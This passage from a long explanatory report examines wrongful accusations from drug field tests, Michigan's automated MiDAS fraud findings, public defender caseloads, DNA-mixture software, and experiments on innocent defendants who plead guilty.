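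Miller and colleagues calculated that about 773,000 drug arrests a year nationwide involve a field test, and that 3.7% of the samples police send to laboratories contain no controlled substance. Together these figures imply about 28,800 arrests a year in which a test wrongly implicates someone. The estimate is rough because the 3.7% includes samples that police never field-tested and leaves out those that never reached a laboratory. Still, even a tenth of that number would be far more than the number of drug exonerations in any year.

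### How far a drug test resembles an AI match

Police and prosecutors use a field test much as they use a face recognition match, as a cheap, quick lead that usually stays out of the trial but can justify an arrest and give prosecutors leverage in plea negotiations. Laboratories rarely tell officers about false positives, so as far as most officers know, the test works. The same could happen with face matches if most of the people arrested plead guilty.

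The main difference is how easily someone can correct the error later. A stored sample can stay testable for years, and a laboratory can identify the compound with great confidence. Running a face search again only produces another similarity score. The evidence that could disprove a match, such as shop footage from another street or a colleague's memory of who worked a shift, may disappear within weeks. Chandler made a similar point about other minor crimes, most of which have no simple test that separates the guilty from the innocent.

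A false face match should be easier to catch in one respect, because the accused person knows they weren't there, whereas someone who bought fake cocaine may not know it was fake. But that knowledge only helps if someone investigates what the accused says. It didn't help Albritton, who said from the start that there were no drugs in her car.

### How MiDAS found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent benefit claims. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." MiDAS applied fixed rules, known as logic trees, and could take a case from an initial flag to the seizure of a tax refund with little or no human involvement.

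A case could begin when an employer's wage records did not match a person's benefit claim. Employers reported wages by quarter but people claimed benefits by week, so the agency sometimes spread the wages evenly over the quarter, as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did with annual income. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and honestly claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,000, which averages about $462 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden wages in all seven weeks of her claim. One real claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice listing her wages as $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014.

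MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If no answer arrived, the rules treated the person as having deliberately committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the person also said that any mistake was unintentional. Intent separates fraud from an ordinary overpayment, but the program could not assess it. An older version of the form had warned people that not answering would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not.

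The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Cole's bill came to $24,530, of which $18,824 was penalty. People had 30 days to appeal, and after that the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### Findings that nobody contested

Many people missed the deadline because they had stopped claiming benefits long before the agency contacted them. Teddy Broe's notices went to an online account he no longer used, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency took his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as late, then reversed its finding six months later. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the agency collected $5,983.71 from her while its letters came back undelivered. When it reconsidered her case in 2016, it again sent its letter to an address where she couldn't receive it.

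Errors in default decisions are hard to detect because a person who never received the letter leaves the same record as a person who had no defence. Both files contain a questionnaire but no reply or appeal.

Michigan's Auditor General published two critical audits in 2016, of MiDAS in February and of the agency's services to claimants in April. The auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal and that many people had never received notice, according to Michigan Public (2016). In the April audit, the auditor also said that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Those who did appeal often faced a long wait, as the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

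### The two reviews

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency first re-checked 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff. Associated Press (2017) reported that about 93% were wrong. The agency then re-checked cases in which staff had played some part. It reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

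Staff may have prevented some errors, but the two groups could also have contained different kinds of cases, and a reversal rate near 50% is far too high either way. The staff had applied the same logic trees as the program, and in some cases it is doubtful that they did much. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the computer log showed that MiDAS had completed the final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

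Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in this second group. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it already had, by the time of the review, information that had arrived after the decision. Much of the review therefore consisted of steps the agency could have taken before accusing anyone.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results of its review in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. It had reversed 85% of 40,195 automated fraud findings and 44% of 22,589 findings that involved staff. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total number of reversals as 43,928.

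Other sources give different figures, mostly because they count different things. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies the 93% error rate to more than 60,000 findings, and Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%.

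| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 93% | Errors in the first 22,427 fully automated findings |
| 92% | Fraud findings that failed on appeal, a small and self-selected group |
| About 40,000 people | Everyone under review, by the agency's estimate in May 2017, including people whose findings it upheld |
| 62,784 findings | All unappealed fraud findings in the final review, against 49,910 people |
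| 43,928 findings | Those that the agency reversed, or 70% |

The last row is the best measure of the damage. If the reversals were spread evenly, they affected about 35,000 people, which is close to the figure of 40,000. Applying the 93% rate to all 60,000 findings would overstate the number of errors, because the later batches had lower error rates.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received more money than they were entitled to but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier report that averaged wages explained most reversals in the second group, because an average can't show what someone earned in a particular week. Even on the agency's account, both the accusation of fraud and the penalty were wrong.

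The reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors appeals alone would have caught. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the period's fraud findings, about 7%. If 92% of those findings were overturned, appeals corrected roughly 4,600, while the agency later reversed 43,928 without an appeal. Appeals would then have caught about 9% of the known errors. This figure is approximate because the audit may have covered a slightly different set of appeals, but only a very large discrepancy would make appeals look like an effective check.

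### Refunds and the settlement

In a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, Michigan agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

Compensation for the wider harm took much longer. Grant Bauserman had protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund anyway and later declared its finding void. He sued in September 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people in his position could seek damages, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The settlement did not cover most of the people whose findings the agency had reversed. According to Kohl, the agency was still treating some unappealed findings as final and taking money from people's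 wages.

### Decisions that came before the evidence

In both states, cases closed before anyone looked at the information that could settle them. Albritton pleaded guilty before a chemist examined the crumb, and MiDAS recorded fraud before anyone asked employers for weekly wages. Officials could then take the guilty plea or the lack of a reply as a sign that the accusation was right. Scott defended his test by saying that innocent people probably don't plead guilty, and under Michigan's rules an unanswered form counted as proof of intent.

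The later checks depended heavily on luck. Michigan re-examined its findings under pressure from lawsuits, auditors and the US Department of Labor. Houston's check required a laboratory manager who insisted on testing everything and a reporter who asked about the results. If the laboratory had stopped testing after guilty pleas, as most American laboratories did, the 298 convictions would probably still stand.

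## Guilty pleas and defence workloads in the court statistics

Trials are almost as rare in federal courts as they were in Harris County's drug cases. Federal courts sentenced 66,662 people in fiscal year 2025, and 97.7% had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Only 1,563 had gone to trial, and the share who did varied greatly by crime.

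| Crime | People sentenced | Sentenced after a trial | Trial share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 405 | 102 | 25.2% |
| Kidnapping | 146 | 30 | 20.5% |
| Sexual abuse | 1,409 | 115 | 8.2% |
| Robbery | 1,249 | 67 | 5.4% |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 5,080 | 186 | 3.7% |
| Drug trafficking | 16,222 | 343 | 2.1% |
| Immigration | 25,119 | 75 | 0.3% |

Someone sentenced for murder was about 84 times as likely to have had a trial as someone sentenced for an immigration offence. Immigration cases make up 38% of the total and raise the overall share of guilty pleas, but it is still 96.4% without them.

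These figures leave out people whose cases ended in acquittal or dismissal. A lawyer who exposes a false match will usually get the charge dropped, so some of the most successful checks never appear in sentencing data. The 97.7% means that a trial tested the evidence against very few of the people whom federal courts punished, though someone may still have examined the evidence without a trial.

State courts handle most American prosecutions, including nearly all shoplifting cases, but no agency publishes an equally detailed annual table covering them all. Guilty pleas account for more than 90% of convictions nationally, but local conditions matter a lot for minor charges. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a defence lawyer who said that people facing misdemeanours in Washington, D.C., have almost no reason to take a plea deal, because the penalties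 are small and a conviction leaves a lasting record.

Some people plead guilty without a lawyer. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Scott v. Illinois* (1979), a state doesn't have to provide one for a minor charge if the defendant receives no jail sentence, and defendants can also give up their right to a lawyer. Nobody seems to count these pleas nationally. These defendants have almost no chance of a defence investigation.

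### How many hours a defence needs

Most felony defendants rely on a publicly funded lawyer, often a public defender employed by a government office. Whether that lawyer can investigate depends heavily on how many other clients they have. The National Public Defense Workload Study, published in 2023 by the research organization RAND, the American Bar Association and other partners, estimated how much time each kind of case requires.

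SMU's *Constitutional Workloads*, a guide to using the study, describes how the researchers recruited 33 experienced defence lawyers and gave them a summary of 17 earlier workload studies. Each lawyer first estimated alone the average time that "reasonably effective assistance" takes in 11 types of case, with separate estimates for eight tasks, such as investigation, work with experts and negotiation. The panel then met in person, looked at the range of answers on a computer and discussed the differences. Lawyers were free to change their estimates, and the discussion went on until the spread of estimates was small enough relative to the median.

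The result was 286 hours for a felony that could bring life without parole and 13.8 hours for a low-level misdemeanour. A lawyer working 40-hour weeks has 2,080 hours a year, enough for about seven such felony cases or 150 such misdemeanour cases.

Under the older national limits, set in 1973, a lawyer could take 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. That leaves 13.9 hours for each felony or 5.2 for each misdemeanour, according to the study as quoted in Seattle University School of Law's *Guidance for Public Defense Attorneys*. Both figures would be lower for a lawyer who takes holidays or spends time on training or administration.

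One objection is that defence lawyers set their own standard. The panel had no prosecutors or judges, and its members based their answers on professional norms, which describe what lawyers believe they ought to do. They had also seen the earlier studies, many of which relied on similar panels, so agreement with those studies is weak evidence. The method also can't show whether a client whose lawyer spends 14 hours is less likely to be wrongly convicted than one whose lawyer spends five.

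These are good reasons not to treat 13.8 hours as a precise figure, but there is better evidence that defenders often fall far short of any plausible standard. The Innocence Project's *New Report Reveals That Missouri Public Defenders May Need Relief from Workload* describes an earlier study in which 375 public defence lawyers in Missouri recorded their time in five-minute blocks. They spent about two hours on each misdemeanour, for which a panel called for 12, and nine hours on each serious felony, for which it called for 47. Even if the panel asked for twice the time needed, the lawyers spent only a third of the necessary time on misdemeanours.

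Some Missouri prosecutors replied that everyone in the courts was overworked, according to the Associated Press' *Mo.'s public defenders overworked, study says*. If they were right, errors would be harder to catch, because an overworked prosecutor also has less time to notice a weak case.

The averages also cover cases that take very different amounts of time. SMU gives the example of a lawyer with ten low-level misdemeanours. Nine end in pleas or dismissals after about four hours each, and one goes to trial and takes 100 hours. The total is 136 hours, close to the 138 the standard allows. The four hours cover an interview, a first look at the evidence and any video, the plea offer and the hearings, but not an independent investigation or an expert. An office could meet the new standard and still check very little in most of its plea cases.

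### Challenging a DNA-mixture program

Software that interprets mixed DNA should be one of the easier kinds for defence lawyers to challenge. A laboratory reports the result, and prosecutors usually want to use it at trial, so the defence can ask a judge to exclude it. The defence has no such opportunity when police use a face match only as a lead.

A swab from a gun may contain small or damaged traces of DNA from several people, too tangled for an analyst to separate by eye. Probabilistic genotyping software compares two explanations for the mixture. If three people left DNA, the first explanation might be that they were the defendant and two strangers, and the second that all three were strangers. The program then calculates a likelihood ratio:

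likelihood ratio = (probability of this DNA result if the defendant contributed) / (probability of this DNA result if the defendant did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the result is 1,000 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. It doesn't mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture. Suppose that, before the test, the defendant was no more likely than any of 10,000 other people to have touched the gun. Multiplying those odds of 1:10,000 by 1,000 gives 1:10, a probability of about 9%.

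The ratio also depends on the analyst's choices, including how many contributors to assume and which explanations to compare. If the defendant's brother might have handled the gun, comparing the defendant with a stranger can be badly misleading, because brothers share much of their DNA.

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 13 public defenders and four technical or legal specialists about challenging forensic software. The interviews ran from December 2022 to August 2023. By then, the developers of one DNA-mixture program claimed that 80% of certified American laboratories had bought it, were testing it for use or were using it.

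The first difficulty was recognizing that a case involved software. A laboratory report might contain little more than "DNA samples tested", and lawyers who didn't know the special wording of likelihood ratios mistook the software's analysis for ordinary DNA analysis. One public defender heard about the local laboratory's new program from an outside expert, asked the laboratory about it, and learned that analysts were already using it in cases.

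Getting information about the program was harder. Companies and agencies often refused to hand over the source code, a working copy or even a description of how the program worked, saying these were trade secrets. Some companies made experts sign a confidentiality agreement before examining the program. One specialist described agreements that, read strictly, would have barred experts from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. Sometimes the records didn't exist. When the same specialist asked a company for its bug reports, it had none.

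Lawyers also needed someone who could interpret what they received. Many people with the right knowledge worked for software companies or government laboratories, and the few independent experts had more requests than they could handle. In one jurisdiction, the court did not pay experts until the end of the case. The laboratory could run the program again with a different explanation, but asking could reveal the defence's strategy. Several interviewees said their laboratories sided with prosecutors, and one said laboratories would often tell prosecutors about such requests and ask for permission.

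Even a lawyer who got through all of this had to persuade a judge. Some judges admitted the results because they trusted DNA evidence in general. That trust is well founded for a good sample from one person, but scientists still dispute how reliable the programs are on complex mixtures. Juries could be just as hard to convince, and one interviewee said a ratio of 800 octillion sounds like certainty to jurors.

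When a challenge looked likely to succeed, prosecutors or the company sometimes withdrew the software evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal, much as they did in Andre's case. Defence lawyers had to put their client first, so they generally welcomed this, but the next defendant's lawyer had to start again.

Seventeen interviews can't show how often any of this happens, and Jin and Salehi did not speak to judges, prosecutors, laboratories or companies. The interviewees' complaints also don't prove that the programs gave wrong answers in their cases. But these lawyers probably knew more about forensic software than most of their colleagues, who would have been more difficult to recruit, so a typical public defender is likely to find challenging it even harder.

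### Fitting a challenge into a caseload

Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to request and argue over records, four to find and brief an expert, and eight to prepare for and attend a hearing. These figures are invented and probably low. They total 15 hours, nearly three times the 5.2 hours available at the 1973 limit and more than the full 13.8 hours in the new standard.

A lawyer can, however, spend little time on most cases to spend more on a few. The table assumes every misdemeanour takes at least the four hours in SMU's example, and shows what a lawyer could do with the rest of the year. The lawyer could either challenge software in some cases, at 15 extra hours each, or take some to trial, at 96 extra hours each. The first row uses a caseload that Cheong and colleagues mention as a high figure for public defenders in Utah.

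| Misdemeanours a year | Hours per case | Spare hours a year | Software challenges possible | Or trials possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 525 (high figure from Utah) | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 (1973 limit) | 5.2 | 480 | 32 (8% of cases) | 5 (1%) |
| 150 (2023 study) | 13.9 | 1,480 | 98 (66%) | 15 (10%) |
| 120 (new limit in Washington State) | 17.3 | 1,600 | 106 (89%) | 16 (14%) |

Thirty-two challenges a year might be enough if software played a part in fewer than 8% of the lawyer's cases. But the lawyer would have to know which cases those were, and would have no time left for trials or any other investigation. A lawyer with 400 misdemeanours a year will therefore probably challenge software only when there is already a sign of error, such as a strong alibi. A client who only says they weren't there is much less likely to get those 15 hours, especially if a plea would let them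 go home.

The gap between the second and third rows is the best argument for lower caseloads. Cutting cases by a little over 60% would triple the number of challenges a lawyer could make, because the lawyer would no longer spend most of the year on the minimum. But lawyers might reasonably decide to use the extra time for visiting clients in jail or looking for witnesses, if they thought that would help more people.

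### Defence offices in 2026

Many offices still have caseloads far above the new standard. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost 75% of county-based defender offices exceeded even the 1973 limits. In 2023 the ACLU of Southern California estimated that properly handling a Los Angeles public defender's caseload would take at least 4,160 hours a year, the equivalent of two full-time jobs.

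On December 1, 2026, the Los Angeles County Public Defender announced that the office would turn away some new misdemeanour clients in Long Beach for three months. It could refuse hundreds of people, according to *L.A. Public Defender, Overburdened, Will Refuse Some New Cases* (Chien, 2026). The office, the largest of its kind in the country, had not done this in decades. Refusing cases protects existing clients, but the people turned away still need a lawyer, and a replacement with just as many cases would be no improvement.

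Courts can also punish a public defender who refuses cases. San Francisco's public defender, Mano Raju, told his staff in May 2025 to decline some new clients. A judge later held him in contempt and fined him $26,000, according to Marketplace's *The nationwide public defense system is at a "breaking point"* (2026). Raju challenged the ruling in an appeals court on November 19, 2026, according to KTVU's *San Francisco Public Defender fights contempt charge in appeals court* (2026), and was still waiting for a decision in early December.

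Other California counties pay private firms to represent defendants. A July 2026 report found that this system leads to caseloads three times the most basic standards (Rubin 2026, *CA's privatized public defense leads to caseloads 3x the most basic standards*). Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney who now campaigns for more defence funding, told Marketplace about an extreme example in San Benito County, where a firm on a flat fee spent less than five minutes with each client, filed no motions and took no cases to trial. A flat fee gives firms an incentive to do this because they earn the same amount however little work they do.

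Boudin also said that California counties spend 56 cents on defence for every dollar on prosecution. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because prosecutors also review cases that never lead to charges and prosecute defendants who hire private lawyers.

Prosecutors face budget cuts too. In June 2026, Sacramento County's district attorney warned the board of supervisors about cuts to the office's misdemeanour unit, according to CBS Sacramento's *Sacramento County DA warns about the impact of cuts to misdemeanor unit*. Such cuts could give defenders more time for each client if they lead prosecutors to file fewer minor charges. But if prosecutors file just as many, they will have less time to spot a bad match before charging someone, and errors will be more likely to reach the plea stage.

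The number of defendants without a lawyer in Oregon fell from more than 4,000 in April 2025 to 1,104 at the end of August 2026, according to Merison (2026), *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*. Anyone who gets a lawyer has a better chance of discovering an error than someone still waiting. But the total alone doesn't show how many people received a lawyer and how many left the list because their case ended, or how much time the new lawyers have for each client.

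From January 2026, Washington State's Supreme Court cut public defenders' annual caseload limits from 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours to 47 or 120, and gave counties up to ten years to comply. Counties will need about three times as many defence lawyers unless prosecutors file far fewer cases, according to The Spokesman-Review. Jesse Salomon, a state senator and former public defender, accepted that there were legitimate complaints about the old limits but called the change "really extreme as a fix."

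Counties face serious practical obstacles to meeting the new limits. The Washington State Association of Counties' *Public Defense Crisis in Washington State* (2026) argues that counties can't raise enough money and that only three states contribute less to public defence. The state's budget covered about 6% of the counties' costs, according to The Daily Herald's *Washington's Supreme Court slashes public defender caseload limits*, which also quotes a critic who asks where all the new lawyers will come from. These objections about money and staff are reasons to doubt that counties will meet the limits on time, but they don't show that the old limits gave lawyers enough time.

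### AI as a defence tool

AI might save defenders some of that time. Cheong and colleagues spoke to 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator between March 2025 and March 2026. All but one were eager to use AI to review evidence, which most described as among the slowest parts of the job.

One lawyer described receiving 12 hours of video, of which perhaps ten had nothing to do with the crime. At the 1973 limit, a lawyer has 5.2 hours for an entire misdemeanour case, too little time to watch it all. Another interviewee had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. A program that transcribes recordings and finds the relevant moments could make such material usable. One public defender said a tool of this kind had just saved two hours, nearly 40% of the 5.2 hours available for a misdemeanour.

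This could help expose AI errors directly. A search of bus footage might show that a client was across town during the theft, which would disprove a false face match without access to the face recognition program. A language model could also flag wording in a laboratory report that indicates the use of DNA-mixture software, which lawyers might otherwise miss.

Most of the interviewees weren't yet using AI in this way. Ten of the 17 had never used it professionally, and only three said their offices had commercial tools for reviewing evidence. Cost was one reason, especially for private lawyers who take public cases. One of them couldn't even afford a standard legal database.

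All of them worried about confidentiality. Before handing over unredacted bank records or warrants that name informants, prosecutors sometimes make the defence agree not to put them into an AI system. Under those agreements, lawyers can't use AI even to transcribe a recording. Offices could avoid some of the risk by running AI software on their own computers, but the agreements would have to allow it.

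More than half of the interviewees found AI output unhelpful or unreliable, mostly in legal research. This complaint may soon be out of date, because models have improved quickly since the first interviews. Better models won't remove the contractual restrictions, though, and the busiest defenders may have the least time to choose and test a tool. These defenders are probably also underrepresented in the study, since several offices that supported it were too overworked to take part.

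If AI cut the minimum time for a misdemeanour from four hours to two, a lawyer with 400 cases would have 1,280 spare hours a year instead of 480, enough for 85 of the 15-hour software challenges instead of 32. AI could also shorten some of the challenges by drafting requests for records or explaining a technical report. But it can't testify as an expert or examine source code that a company refuses to hand over.

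The estimate also assumes that the lawyer keeps the same number of clients. An overloaded office would have good reasons to use the extra hours to represent more people. The Los Angeles office, for example, could accept the clients it is now turning away, but each of them might still get only a few hours of a lawyer's time.

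## Experiments on innocent people who plead guilty

Extra hours don't help a lawyer whose client has already pleaded guilty, so it matters how often innocent people accept a plea offer. Court records can't show this, because they don't identify which defendants are innocent. So psychologists have run experiments in which they accuse people of wrongdoing and know for certain who did it.

Innocent people sometimes plead guilty, even in murder cases. *Victims of Coercive Plea Bargaining* (Dervan, Edkins and Johnson, 2023) describes how police in Arlington, Virginia, questioned David Vasquez about a rape and murder in 1984. Vasquez had an IQ below 70, and the officers corrected his account until it fitted the crime. Semen from the scene did not match his blood type, so prosecutors suggested that he had not acted alone. They offered to drop the death penalty if he pleaded guilty. He did so on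 his lawyer's advice and received 20 years. Three years later a similar murder in the same neighbourhood led police to the real killer, and the governor pardoned Vasquez in 1989.

### A staged accusation of cheating

Dervan and Edkins (2013) ran the best-known experiment, at a small technical university in the south-eastern US. Each student thought the study was about problem solving and was paired with a second student who secretly worked for the researchers. The pair solved three logic problems together and then had to solve three more alone. In half of the sessions, the second student asked for help with the individual problems. Nearly every participant gave it, which broke the rules and made them guilty. In the other sessions, the second student didn't ask for help, and the participant stayed innocent.

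A research assistant, who did not know whether anyone had cheated, then told every participant that the two students had given the same wrong answers to two questions. The chance of that happening by accident was supposedly less than 4%. Participants could admit to cheating and lose the course credit they had earned by taking part. If they didn't, the case would go to a review board, which they were told found 80% to 90% of students guilty. If the board found them guilty, they would lose the credit, their faculty adviser would become involved, and they would have to do hours of ethics training.

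The final analysis included 76 students. Of the 37 guilty students, 33 (89%) took the deal, and so did 22 of the 39 innocent ones (56%). Their comments afterwards suggest that many wanted to avoid the hearing and get the matter over with. Because the sample is small, the true rate for innocent students in this situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

Guilty students accepted the plea offer about 1.6 times as often as innocent students (33 of 37, compared with 22 of 39). The article describes them as more than six times as likely to accept, but that figure is a ratio of odds (33 to 4, compared with 22 to 17).

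Another research team later adapted the design for two experiments, and guilty students again accepted the plea offer significantly more often than innocent ones. In the second experiment, changing the chance of a guilty finding affected only the innocent students' decisions. Guilty students may accept a punishment partly because they deserve it, whereas innocent students have little to consider except the odds. If the same is true of defendants, a convincing-looking false face match would put the most pressure to plead guilty on the people it wrongly identifies.

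Earlier experiments found far fewer false admissions. In 1978 Larry Gregory and colleagues asked 143 male students to imagine being charged with armed robbery, and 18% of the "innocent" students accepted a plea offer, compared with 83% of the "guilty". The team then staged a real accusation with only 16 students. None of the eight innocent students took the deal, but six of the eight guilty ones did. In a 2005 study of interrogation by Melissa Russano and colleagues, 14% of innocent students confessed when offered a deal. That rose to 43% when the interrogator also played down the seriousness of what they were accused of. An accusation alone doesn't make most innocent people admit guilt. Near-certain defeat at a hearing probably explains much of the 56% in Dervan and Edkins's experiment.

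### A simulated prosecution

Miko Wilford and colleagues published a much larger experiment in 2021, with 525 people from an online recruitment service and 596 students. *When pleas precede evidence* (Wilford, Gonzales and Khairalla, 2024) describes the design and reuses the data. Participants played the defendant in a computer simulation of a theft and of a hit-and-run. A prosecutor presented the evidence, the defendant went to a holding cell, and a flashback revealed whether they had committed the crime. A defence lawyer then told them that their chance of conviction was 20%, 50% or 80%, and that they would get 6, 12 or 18 months in jail if they pleaded guilty. If they lost at trial, they could get up to 24 months.

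Guilty participants accepted plea offers 47.9% of the time and innocent participants 13.7%. These rates are averages over all nine combinations of odds and offers, only four of which made the plea clearly better than a trial on average. At a 20% chance of conviction, for example, the expected sentence at trial is at most 4.8 months (0.2 × 24), which is less than even the six-month offer. The 13.7% therefore doesn't measure how often innocent people accept an attractive deal.

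### Seeing the evidence before pleading

George Alvarez was a special education student in Brownsville, Texas, when he pleaded guilty to assaulting an officer. Four years into his sentence, a video emerged that prosecutors had never obtained from the police, and a court eventually found him innocent. He sued the city, but a federal appeals court ruled that he had no constitutional right to the evidence because he had pleaded guilty.

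Luna and Redlich (2020), in *Unintelligent Decision-Making*, tested whether fuller disclosure changes what defendants do. They asked 100 students to play someone accused of robbing and badly injuring a man in his home. Half received the whole case file, including four pieces of evidence that pointed to the victim's estranged wife. The others received a version with those passages and about half of the interview questions blacked out. All were told that they had a 65% chance of conviction at trial and would probably get 10 to 17 years if convicted, or two to five if they pleaded guilty.

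Of the students who saw the full file, 30% pleaded guilty, compared with 40% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to reliably detect a real effect of that size, which would take about 350 people in each group. Students who saw the full file rated the evidence as weaker and their chance of conviction as lower (53% against 64%), and students who thought the evidence was weak were less likely to plead guilty. These results modestly support early disclosure, at least when the hidden material helps the defendant.

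The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether disclosure protects innocent people, because only two of the 50 innocent students accepted the offer. Students who received the edited file could also see from the black bars that something was missing, whereas a defendant has no such warning when a police report leaves out a face search.

### Trial penalties, detention and advice

The trial penalty is the gap between the sentence offered for a guilty plea and the sentence expected after a conviction at trial. Dervan and Edkins tested its effect by varying how much ethics training students faced if they refused the deal and lost. Among innocent students, 52% took the deal when they risked nine hours of seminars, and 61% did when they risked a weekly course lasting a semester. The difference was not statistically significant, and the later team found no significant effect either. In the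 1978 robbery experiment, the size of the penalty affected only guilty participants' decisions.

Trial penalties may still affect whether innocent people plead guilty. Each experiment compared only a few penalties, and Dervan and Edkins suggest that a penalty might have a sharp effect once it is big enough to frighten people, with further increases changing little. The difference between nine hours of seminars and a semester-long course is also a poor stand-in for the difference between probation and ten years in prison.

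The type of evidence also seems to affect whether innocent people plead guilty. DiFava, Bettens and colleagues (2024), in *Confession evidence results in more true and false guilty pleas than eyewitness evidence*, found that both guilty and innocent mock defendants were more likely to plead guilty when the case rested on a confession than when it rested on an eyewitness. Incorrect evidence may therefore produce more false pleas when it seems hard to contest. A computer match could have a similar effect if defendants and their lawyers believe juries trust it.

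Evidence on detention has to come from real courts. Pokorny's dissertation combines several studies and estimates that pretrial detention raises the likelihood of a guilty plea or conviction by 15.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 19.3). This estimate doesn't separate innocent defendants from guilty ones, but its direction is what one would expect. Vera's *In the Shadows*, a review of plea research, also calls the link between detention and conviction definitive, and notes that people in jail can lose their income and housing.

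Detention can make a plea attractive even to someone who is sure of winning. Suppose a man who is certain of acquittal has spent 30 days in jail and his trial is four months away. His expected sentence is zero, but if he refuses an offer of time served, he will spend four more months in jail. *Urgent issues and prospects in guilty plea research and practice* (2025), a collection of expert commentaries, lists time-served offers among the current problems with pleas. Prosecutors also make such offers to people already in prison for crimes they did not commit, and a plea can prevent an official exoneration.

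These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of legal advice. Dervan and Edkins gave their students no lawyer, and the lawyer in the 2021 simulation told participants the odds of conviction and the plea offer. Dervan and Edkins think a lawyer would have made little difference because the students would have faced the same choice. That may be true of a lawyer who only explains the deal, but one who finds an alibi changes the odds of conviction and perhaps the deal.

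### How much a plea adds to a weak lead

Even if some innocent people accept offers, a guilty plea is still evidence of guilt, because guilty people accept more often. To calculate how strong that evidence is, Wilford and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier odds by a ratio, as in the DNA-mixture example:

odds of guilt after a plea = odds of guilt before it × (share of guilty people who plead ÷ share of innocent people who plead)

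With the rates from the 2021 simulation, the last term is 47.9 ÷ 13.7, or about 3.5. If a defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty before the plea, the plea raises the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 3.5:1, a probability of 77.8%. If the chance before the plea is 80%, the odds rise from 4:1 to 14:1, a probability of 93.3%.

Suppose police have a face match and little else, and only 20% of such suspects are guilty (an invented figure). Among 1,000 suspects, 200 are guilty and 800 are innocent. If all of them are offered a plea deal, about 96 of the guilty and 110 of the innocent accept. Only 47% of those who plead guilty are then guilty, so a guilty plea is slightly more likely to be false than true.

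The plea raises the probability of guilt by 27 percentage points in the weak case and 13 in the strong one, but the weak case starts too low for that rise to be enough. To take a suspect from 20% to 95%, guilty people would have to be 76 times as likely as innocent people to plead guilty. Starting from 80%, a ratio of less than five is enough. In the strong case, the plea confirms what other evidence has already largely established, whereas in the weak case it has to replace an investigation that police never did.

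The factor of 3.5 comes from a single experiment, and other designs give very different results.

| Experiment | Guilty who accepted | Innocent who accepted | Factor | Chance of guilt after a plea, if 20% before | Chance of guilt after a plea, if 80% before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating accusation (Dervan and Edkins) | 89% | 56% | 1.6 | 28% | 86% |
| 2021 simulation (Wilford and colleagues) | 48% | 14% | 3.5 | 47% | 93% |
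| Imagined robbery (1978) | 83% | 18% | 4.6 | 54% | 95% |
| Case file experiment (Luna and Redlich) | 66% | 4% | 16.5 | 80% | 99% |

The factor in the last row depends on the two innocent students who accepted, and would have been 6.6 if five had. The first row is more worrying, because it comes from the only experiment in the table in which participants believed the punishment was real. The factor is likely to shrink as offers improve. If a deal is so good that nearly everyone takes it, innocent or guilty, the factor is close to one and the plea provides almost no information.

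Wilford and colleagues count someone as guilty if the state could prove it at trial. Their figures of 50% and 80% are rough estimates for cases soon after arrest and shortly before trial. But after a false match, an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit may be easy to convict. The calculation in the weak case should therefore use the chance that the suspect committed the crime, which may be well below the chance of a conviction.

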